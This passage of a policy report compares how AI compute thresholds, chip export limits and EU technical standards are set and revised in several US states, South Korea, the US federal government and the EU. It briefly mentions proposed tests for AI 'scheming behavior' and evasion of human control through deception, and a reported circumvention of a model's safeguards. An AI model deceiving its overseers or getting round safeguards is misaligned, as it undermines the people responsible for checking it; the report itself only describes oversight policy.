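In other respects the act was stricter than California's. It barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers also had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. But the act gave no agency the power to write rules or the duty to review its definitions.

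In January 2026 State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the act's sponsor, introduced a replacement, which became law in March. The new text (New York State Senate, 2026) drops the cost floor, the distillation clause and the ban on risky releases, and uses California's definitions almost word for word. It defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum penalties fell by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act applies from 1 January 2027.

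New York went further than California in one way, by creating an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, and authorising it to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office can also require companies to report or publish more information, such as what happened after a safety incident.

This power almost certainly does not extend to the 10^26 threshold. The act's definitions set the number, leaving nothing to implement, and the act instead gives the office an advisory role in changing it. From 1 January 2028 the office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with "recommended updates to this article, if any". Unlike California's Department of Technology, the office need not review the definitions, and it could reasonably recommend nothing.

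The office may still have some influence over which models the threshold covers. Developers must count the compute used for "other material modifications" to a model, but the act does not define that phrase. It also does not specify whether they must count compute used to generate synthetic training data. A rule on either point would arguably implement the act, and it would change whether the threshold covers some models.

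In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, Bullock (2026) writes that the office could use its rulemaking power to get more informative reports from companies. He contrasts this with California, where xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. But he doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as rigorously as a federal department could.

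### Illinois requires audits but leaves the criteria open

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Its definition of a frontier model matches California's, and only the legislature can change it. A separate Illinois bill, described in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act*, would have directed a state department to review the definitions and recommend updates. That bill went back to a Senate committee on 22 May, the day after the Senate passed SB 315.

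Illinois kept the independent audit requirement that California had dropped from SB 53. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's framework requirements, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. The company must publish a redacted version of the audit report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

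No Illinois official sets the audit criteria. Bullock points out that the act gives no agency explicit power to write rules, so auditors have only its text to guide them. The act requires them to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have "demonstrated competence".

This wording works somewhat like dynamic incorporation by reference, because auditors must follow better practices as the profession develops them, even if the law is not amended. But Illinois did not name a document or a standards body, and the field has few accepted standards to follow. At first, the auditors and the companies that pay them will largely decide what an audit involves. Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by being undemanding, restrained mainly by the uncertain threat of a lawsuit. He thinks the drafting is good but that Illinois lacks the capacity to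 run a technical audit programme for companies in other states.

### South Korea sets the number by decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, requires companies responsible for AI systems trained with a large amount of compute to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act leaves the exact compute threshold to a presidential decree, a binding regulation that the president issues under a statute.

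Decree No. 36053 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Under the decree, the system must also use state-of-the-art technology and have a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters.

Under the state-of-the-art condition, a system above 10^26 operations will drop out of the law once it is no longer among the most advanced, without anyone amending the decree. This addresses one way a fixed number becomes outdated, but it does not bring in capable systems below the threshold. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, GPT-5 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so it would have fallen outside the law regardless of the other two conditions.

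The extra conditions also make the test harder to apply. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a paper for the Stimson Center think tank, Lee (2026) reports that the standard is still unclear and that the country's human rights commission warned of gaps and loopholes in the decree. Lee describes the threshold as a speed of 10^26 operations per second, but it is a cumulative total, as the law firm Cooley correctly describes it. A speed of 10^26 would be a million times the threshold that SB 1047 set for computing clusters, so no system would come close to it.

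#### How the government made the decree, and how it could change it

The ministry planned to publish a draft by the end of June 2025 but did not release the first one until 8 September. The formal public comment period ran from 12 November to 22 December. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported two days later that the ministry would make no major changes. Commenters had focused on the definitions, the transparency and safety duties, and the rules for "high-impact" AI, a separate category based on how people use a system. President Lee Jae Myung signed the decree on 21 January 2026, and it took effect the next day along with the Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*.

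The formal process therefore took ten weeks, compared with at least four months for an EU delegated act. The government can amend the decree by the same process, in which the ministry publishes a draft for comment, the cabinet considers it and the president signs it. The National Assembly does not vote on the decree, although it could fix the number itself by passing an act.

A later president could lower the threshold to 10^25 or raise it to 10^28 in the same ten weeks. A ministry could also loosen the law through the two extra conditions, since a narrow reading of "state-of-the-art" could exclude most systems without changing the number. Dropping compute as the measure would probably require the Assembly to amend the Act, since the Act itself refers to compute.

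South Korea's government is deferring investigations and fines under the law for at least a year from January 2026, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. The fines are also small, at no more than 30 million won (about $20,000). Cooley lists the grounds for a fine as failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative, and disobeying corrective orders or refusing inspections. A company that neglected its safety duties would therefore risk a fine only if it also ignored an order to correct the problem.

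Lee notes that companies had asked for more time and that one lawmaker had proposed delaying the Act until January 2029. The grace period gave companies much of what they wanted without a vote in the Assembly. Granting it would have been just as easy if the Assembly had written 10^26 into the Act, because putting a threshold in a statute does not oblige a ministry to enforce it.

### Four federal proposals

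Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 to collect comments before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would regulate frontier models and cover other subjects, such as education and employment data. Seven weeks later they and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which deals only with frontier models. Three of its sponsors are Republicans and three are Democrats, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026).

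Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would bar companies from deploying a model above 10^26 operations unless they complied with a Department of Energy testing programme, according to LegisLetter's bill summary, *S. 2938*. The tests would look for dangers such as loss of control and "scheming behavior", as described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

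The AI company Anthropic has written its own bill and shared it with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's article of 5 November, calls it an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. The bill builds on a framework Anthropic published in June, which covers a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue is above $500 million or its annual AI research budget is above $1 billion.

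| Proposal | Fixed in the text | Who could revise it | Must Congress approve? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10^26 operations; revenue and AI spending levels for larger developers | A Commerce Department official, who could only raise them | Not for an increase; a cut needs a new act | Introduced on 23 July and sent to two House committees |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for large developers | The sponsors' summary lists no power to change these numbers | Probably, for these numbers; not for rules on audits and reports | Discussion draft |
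| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | 10^26 operations | The Energy Department would send Congress a plan for a permanent system and update it yearly | Yes, to continue the programme after seven years | Senate bill, not enacted |
| Anthropic's draft | Power to block a model only for a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Baker Botts mentions no power to revise this | Unclear, because the text is private | Private draft |

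The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

The Great American AI Act follows the state definitions closely but adds a revenue test for every frontier developer, not just large ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* shows that the draft delegates the testing rules rather than fixing them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would license the auditors and could revoke a licence if an auditor's methods became obsolete.

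### A threshold that can only rise

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model the same way California does. It also creates two groups of larger companies, measured over three years. "Large" developers have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, and "very large" developers have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

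A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could increase any of these figures through notice and comment. A new figure could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The Under Secretary would also have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the decision and the reasons for it, even if nothing changed. The EU AI Act does not require this of the Commission.

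Restrepo describes the thresholds as adjustable by rule as technology evolves, but the bill allows only upward adjustment. This conflicts with the bill's criteria. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better training methods are mainly a reason to lower such a threshold.

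Suppose a model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations turns out to be dangerous just as the bill becomes law. If training efficiency triples every year, a developer could build an equally capable model with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations by the first review two years later. The Under Secretary could publish that finding but could not act on it. Congress would have to pass a new act to cover such models.

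An increase would be much easier. An administration that wanted fewer rules could propose 10^28 operations and would not need a vote in Congress. The criteria would give a court some grounds to reject a number that left dangerous models uncovered. It is less clear whether a later administration could reverse a lawful increase. The bill gives no power to reduce a threshold, but US agencies can normally repeal their own rules, so the Under Secretary could perhaps withdraw the increase and restore 10^26.

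The threshold would also limit the government's emergency powers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If an Under Secretary had raised the threshold to 10^27, a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would fall outside both this power and the reporting duties.

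The bill is more flexible about tests. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks and would have to review them every year. Very large developers (roughly five companies, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*) would have to hire a licensed verification organisation. Each organisation would propose its own benchmarks and methods and explain how it would update them. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence if technology made its methods obsolete.

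This arrangement avoids two weaknesses in the state laws. Illinois has no official who can reject a poor audit method, and California lets developers choose their own tests. The bill would not require officials to write a list of tests, but a verification organisation that let its methods become outdated would lose its business.

The arrangement would still depend on who ran the Commerce Department. Bullock, writing about similar provisions in the June draft, notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock would want the legal structure in place anyway, so that a more interested administration could use it.

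### One number and several legislatures

A shared threshold saves companies work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect created a national compliance standard, because developers release their most advanced models in all three. A company can add up a model's training compute once, under one set of counting rules, and know whether it is a frontier model in all three states.

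The saving is fairly modest, however, because most of the expense of complying comes from the duties attached to the definition, and those differ by state. New York requires companies to report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the new office's costs, and Illinois will require them to have an annual audit from 2028.

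The disadvantage is that no state can update the shared number for the others. Their timetables already differ, with New York's first report due a year after California's. The Center for Data Innovation warns that the legal definitions may diverge further.

One state can tighten much of the regime alone, but loosening it takes California, New York and Illinois together. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and offers it nationwide. If California raised its threshold to 10^27, the company would no longer have duties there for that model, but New York and Illinois would still require nearly the same reports. If California instead lowered its threshold to 10^25, companies with models between 10^25 and 10^26 would have to publish reports that anyone in the country could read.

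The shared threshold is therefore harder to reverse than any one state's law. If a new governor and legislature in Illinois repealed SB 315, the reporting duties would survive elsewhere. But if 10^26 comes to cover many harmless models, companies will have to wait for the slowest legislature to change it. That delay is probably tolerable for a duty to disclose. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank's comparison of the three laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Audits cost more, but only Illinois requires them, so it could ease that burden without waiting for other legislatures.

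The legislatures have also moved fairly quickly so far. New York replaced its act within three months of the new bill's introduction, and the two houses in Illinois passed SB 315 within about a week of each other in May 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, lists related bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If those pass with the same threshold, more legislatures would have to act.

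A state may be reluctant to tighten its law alone. New York's law had a clause on distilled models that California's lacked, and New York dropped it when it aligned its law with California's. The clause was flawed, but it would have been the first real test of a rule for distilled models, one of the main gaps in compute thresholds. A state that now wants to try a capability test, or a lower threshold for distilled models, will have to argue against the convenience of a common definition.

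The FRONTIER Act would solve the coordination problem by barring states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. Its sponsors name SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the laws they want to preempt. One federal rule could then raise the threshold for the whole country. But if a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations proved dangerous, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold and states probably could not step in. The Great American AI Act's broader bar on state laws about AI development would at least expire after three years.

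The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI develop a capability-based definition and update it regularly. Officials could then tighten or loosen the definition as needed, but a later administration could also rewrite it for every state at once. A more cautious change to the FRONTIER Act would let states regulate models below the federal threshold. If a future Under Secretary raised that threshold too far, states could again regulate the models that federal law no longer covered.

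## Thresholds set by the US executive: the 2023 order and the chip export rules

Until Congress passes one of these bills, federal thresholds for advanced AI depend on the executive branch. Since 2022, presidents and the Commerce Department have set thresholds for AI models and for the chips that train them. They could act quickly because older laws on defence production and export control gave them broad powers and let them choose the numbers. Their successors could undo the thresholds just as quickly, sometimes without amending any published rule.

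### The 10^26 placeholder

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), combined a description of dangerous models with a placeholder number. Its examples of dangerous abilities were helping with weapons, carrying out automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. To count as a "dual-use foundation model," a model also had to have at least tens of billions of weights and work in many contexts. It counted even if its developer had added safeguards or if it needed an easy modification to gain the dangerous abilities.

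Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order's reporting duties applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second

The biological threshold was a thousandth of the general one, since models of DNA or proteins typically need far less compute than large language models. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that the department could replace the whole set of conditions, whereas California's SB 1047 would have let its agency change only the compute figures.

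The Commerce Department acted quickly at first, sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models on 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). A company that planned to train a model above 10^26 operations within six months would have had to notify the department every quarter. It would then have had 30 days to answer questions, such as how it protected the model's weights and what its safety tests had found. The department estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that answering would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

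The proposal was the department's first opportunity to update the numbers, and it kept the threshold at 10^26 operations. It specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third, which computers often do in a single step, would count as two operations. A developer that counted it as one could have reported a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations as 7.5 × 10^25, which is under the threshold. The proposal also changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the minimum connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some clusters, and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, which would have added others.

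The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and the department never issued a final rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revokes 78 orders and memoranda, with the AI order 59th on the list. Its opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", and does not discuss AI. Trump did not have to argue that 10^26 was the wrong number or explain why companies should stop reporting.

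Trump did not change the law that Biden had used to require the reports. That law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether US industry can support national defence, and a later president could use it to restore the reporting duty. A finished rule from the department would have protected the threshold somewhat better, because the new administration would have had to repeal the rule formally or stop enforcing it.

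### The first chip limits and the gap they left

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict exports to protect national security, and the Commerce Department decides which products need a licence. The act largely exempts export rules from the usual requirement for public comment, so Commerce can change a technical parameter in weeks.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if its processing score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. These limits were just low enough to cover Nvidia's A100, which performed 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of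 4,992, and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

The data speed mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow connections leave chips waiting for one another. But a chip that met only one of the conditions could still be exported. Nvidia cut the data speed to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the resulting chips, the A800 and H800, in China. The H800 scored about 15,800, the same as the H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time, and more than three times the limit. Developers could reduce the effect of slower connections by arranging the work so that chips exchanged less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

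Commerce rewrote the test in October 2023. It dropped data speed, kept the processing score under the name total processing performance, and added performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Density was meant to stop a company from splitting a powerful chip into several small ones that each fell below 4,800. For chips designed for data centres, the new limits were:

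| Total processing performance | Performance density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | advance notice, after which Commerce could require a licence |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | advance notice, after which Commerce could require a licence |

The second rule came about a year after the first, whereas officials had taken more than ten years to replace MTOPS, the flawed unit in the supercomputer controls.

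Nvidia then designed the H20 chip to fit the new limits. Its total processing performance was 2,368 and its density was about 2.9, just under the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. But its memory, which the 2023 limits did not cover, was faster than the H100's. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a model is producing answers rather than being trained.

### The diffusion rule

On 15 January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration issued a much broader export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required licences to send advanced chips to most of the world and capped the number that most countries could buy. For the first time, companies also needed permission to export the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose weights are not public), defined as models trained with at least 10^26 operations. When President Trump revoked Biden's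 2023 order five days later, the 10^26 figure remained in this rule.

The drafters designed the control on model weights to adjust without amendment. It exempted models with public weights and closed models less powerful than the best public one, so it would have covered fewer closed models as public ones improved. According to the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, the rule also presumed that some cloud services would lead to an unauthorised export of controlled weights, which in effect stopped cloud companies from providing those services to Chinese customers. Setting the rule aside appears to have removed that barrier.

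Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), that enforcement staff had been told not to enforce the rule and that a formal repeal and a replacement would follow.

Neither had followed a year later. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, so companies had a binding text that the government said it would ignore. An industry official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) called relying on a website notice that contradicted a published rule "a really scary place to be". Some companies had heard that they could still use the exceptions the rule had created, although the department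 had announced that it would repeal them.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to Congress before it can take effect, and Congress can then vote to cancel it. The department replied that it was only exercising enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 2026). An agency may decide which violations to pursue first, but this instruction covered every company and had no end date. The department had also told GAO that the decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to describe as an internal matter.

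The ruling had little immediate effect. GAO cannot order the department to enforce anything, and President Trump could veto a vote by Congress to cancel the press release. The law firm Pillsbury advises exporters to keep checking their sales against the diffusion rule, because the government has five years to bring a case and a later administration might decide to enforce the rule.

In March 2026 the department withdrew a draft replacement rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The department had promised that its new rules would not resemble Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework, but Freifeld (2026) reported that people familiar with the draft thought it looked quite burdensome too. The law firm Miller & Chevalier reported that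 the department planned to repeal the diffusion rule formally by the end of September 2026.

Unlike Biden's order, the diffusion rule was a published regulation, but that status preserved only its text. The administration could have repealed the rule properly without waiting for public comments, but did not.

### Sales of the H20 and H200

The Trump administration began by tightening the controls on chips for China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence to sell the H20 there, or any other chip with similar memory or connection speeds. This closed the gap in the 2023 limits without changing the published thresholds.

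Three months later, Nvidia said the government had assured the company that it would grant the licences. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December he announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. The H200 has about the same total processing performance as the H100, and nearly seven times that of the H20.

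Commerce put the H200 decision into a regulation in January 2026. A chip still needs a licence if its total processing performance is 4,800 or more. The department previously presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips, but it now judges applications case by case if a chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory runs at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must show, among other things, that US customers have enough supply, and sales to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the US. The main threshold has the same value as in 2023 but restricts exports much less, because the new figure of 21,000 determines which chips have a realistic chance of approval.

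### Thresholds that companies cannot see

In June 2026 President Trump issued an order on frontier models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets no compute threshold and instead tells the director of the National Security Agency, which runs US electronic intelligence, to decide how strong a model's cyberattack abilities must be to make it a "covered frontier model". Officials measure those abilities with classified tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for setting the cyberattack threshold.

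A test of abilities addresses the main weakness of the 10^26 threshold because it can cover small models. Keeping the test's threshold secret also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below it. But a developer cannot tell whether its model is covered and has to ask the government. That is tolerable here because the scheme is voluntary. Developers may give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order rules out any compulsory licence. A secret threshold would be much harder to defend in a law that imposed penalties, because a company could not know whether it was breaking the law.

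About two weeks after the order, the administration used export controls against two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after a report that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide because it could not separate foreign users from American ones in real time. Officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. The department lifted the controls on 30 June but reserved the right to reconsider.

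A year after the department stopped enforcing a general rule on model weights, the administration restricted two models by name and negotiated the conditions with their developer. Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's AI plan, said that the administration's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". Acting quickly had an advantage if the flaw was serious, because a compute threshold does not change when someone finds a new way around a model's safeguards. The legal basis for the restrictions was less clear, and four members of Congress from both parties wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask what it was.

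### Bills to fix the chip limits

Members of both parties in Congress have tried to take some of these decisions away from the executive, with bills that restrict chip sales in different ways.

The GAIN AI Act would make chip companies offer advanced chips to US customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. As first drafted, it also declared that the US should refuse export licences for chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, which would have turned the Commerce Department's figure into a policy set by Congress. The Senate passed a version in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill, but the final defence act left it out.

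**The SAFE Chips Act** would freeze the limits for 30 months. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced it in December 2025, four days before the H200 announcement. During the freeze, the department would have to refuse licences to sell China, Russia, Iran or North Korea any chip more advanced than those already allowed. After that, it could change the limits but would have to brief Congress a month before a change took effect.

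The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review individual sales of advanced chips, much as it reviews arms exports. The administration would have to notify Congress of licences, and Congress would have 30 days to block them by joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by a large majority in January 2026. Its main weakness is that a president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale the president wanted.

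Like the federal bills on frontier models, all three will lapse if the current Congress ends without passing them.

The H800 is a good argument against writing chip limits into a statute. If Congress had enacted the two conditions of October 2022, Nvidia could have kept selling a chip with three times the threshold processing score until Congress passed another act. The H20 letter shows that a second gap opened within two years of the first being closed. Chip designers build products to fall just below the limits, so a limit fixed in statute would become ineffective faster here than in most fields.

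The H200 decision supports the other side of the argument, because the same department used the same powers to approve sales to China of a chip as powerful as the one it had blocked in 2022. Whether this was a reversal or an update depends on what the limits were for. The 4,800 figure was based on the A100, a chip from 2020, and by December 2025 Nvidia was selling a newer generation than the H200. The limit had to rise at some point if the aim was to keep China a generation behind, but the sales worked directly against the aim if it was to restrict how much computing power Chinese developers could buy. Supporters also argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and take customers from Huawei, the main Chinese supplier.

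Of the three bills, the SAFE Chips Act deals best with both problems. It would require the department to refuse certain licences for 30 months but would not stop it from restricting more chips. Officials could still respond if Nvidia designed another chip to fit just under the limits, but they could not approve a more powerful one during that time. The time limit matters because a permanent version would eventually cover ordinary computers, as the supercomputer limits nearly did. The drawback is that the government could not relax a limit during the 30 months, even if it no longer served any purpose.

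A statute would still leave much of the system to the executive. Since October 2025 the administration has published no additions to the Entity List, the department's trade blacklist, according to Reuters reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues. In June 2026 more than 100 companies that an interagency committee had approved for listing, including DeepSeek, were still waiting to be added. The official in charge had reportedly held them back to avoid tension with China, and the limits on chip performance would not have required him to list them.

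## European technical standards and the delay of the AI Act's high-risk rules

US officials set the limits on chip exports themselves, while the EU leaves much of the technical detail of its AI Act to private organisations that write standards. The standards were late, and in July 2026 Parliament and the Council postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months.

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk because of its use, such as hiring or law enforcement, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device. Training compute is irrelevant to this classification, although the Act uses it for a separate category, general-purpose models, which it presumes to have systemic risk above 10^25 operations. The technical parameters that matter for high-risk systems are therefore mostly measures and tests.

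### From a broad requirement to a technical standard

Article 15 of the Act requires software that ranks job applicants to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness (the ability to keep working when inputs contain errors or conditions change). The Act sets no figure and does not specify how to measure accuracy. A company selling such software could count how often the software agrees with experienced recruiters, or how often it rejects a qualified applicant. Software with a good overall score might still do badly with older applicants.

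The EU has written many product laws this way since 1985. Legislators set "essential requirements", and European standards supply the detail. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission describes the steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies. For the AI Act these are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organisations.
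2. Their joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, drafts the standards. Commission officials attend as observers.
3. National members and other interested parties comment on each draft during an "enquiry", and a formal vote normally follows.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request. If it is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal.

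Publication gives a *harmonised standard* its legal effect. If a company then follows the standard, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). An accuracy standard could specify which errors the seller of the hiring software should count, what test data to use and what to record.

Companies do not have to follow the standard, but those that don't would have to show by other means that their systems' accuracy was appropriate, and an authority might disagree. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, a manufacturer whose product is a high-risk AI system can use that option only if it has applied standards, or their official substitutes, that cover all the Act's requirements for the system.

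Under Article 41, the Commission can write its own substitutes for harmonised standards, called *common specifications*. It may do so only if no harmonised standard has been published or is expected within a reasonable time, and the standards bodies have refused a request, missed the deadline, or delivered standards that do not meet the request or neglect fundamental rights. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but a company that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

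Article 41 serves a similar purpose to the light bulb backstop but is weaker. If the standards bodies miss a deadline, the Commission is allowed to act but not required to, and it can always argue that a standard is on its way. After the bodies missed their first deadline, the Commission sent them a new request.

### Three years for the first standard

The Commission first requested the standards in 2023, before the Act had passed, with a deadline of the end of April 2025. It replaced the request in June 2025. That October the standards bodies decided to save time by skipping the formal vote on a draft if its enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. The committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, so companies might have to use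 a standard with known problems.

EN 18286 was the first standard to complete the process. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures and records a company uses to control its work. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). That was more than three years after the first request. The last stage alone, from the enquiry to publication of the reference, took about a year, which is longer than a delegated act needs once the Commission has a draft.

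EN 18286 gives companies a clearer way to comply with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), claims that the standard "changes everything". But the standard applies to every sector, so it can specify how the seller of the hiring software should organise its checks without specifying how accurate the software must be.

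Two other drafts reached the enquiry stage in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) covers how companies find and reduce risks, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. The committee has published 18 documents and is developing 35 more, including the risk management draft, according to a list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité that already includes EN 18286. None of the main published documents on the list covers accuracy, so the seller would still have to work out what Article 15 demands.

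If the two drafts take as long as EN 18286 did, they will have legal effect in spring 2027. Updates will also take time because the published reference names the 2026 edition of EN 18286, an approach known as static incorporation. The next edition will give no presumption of conformity until the Commission reviews it and publishes a new reference.

### A start date tied to standards, or a fixed one

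The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that they apply only after it had adopted a decision "confirming that adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), a comparison of the texts by the law firm William Fry, reproduces the clause.

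Companies would then have had six months to comply for uses such as hiring and 12 months for products, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposes expansion of AI regulatory sandboxes and real world testing*. Without a decision, the rules would have started on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the EU was not backing down from the rules and only wanted standards and guidelines in place first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

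Parliament and the Council kept the two final dates and removed the Commission's decision. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending law they signed on 8 July 2026, the rules apply on those dates whether or not the standards are ready.

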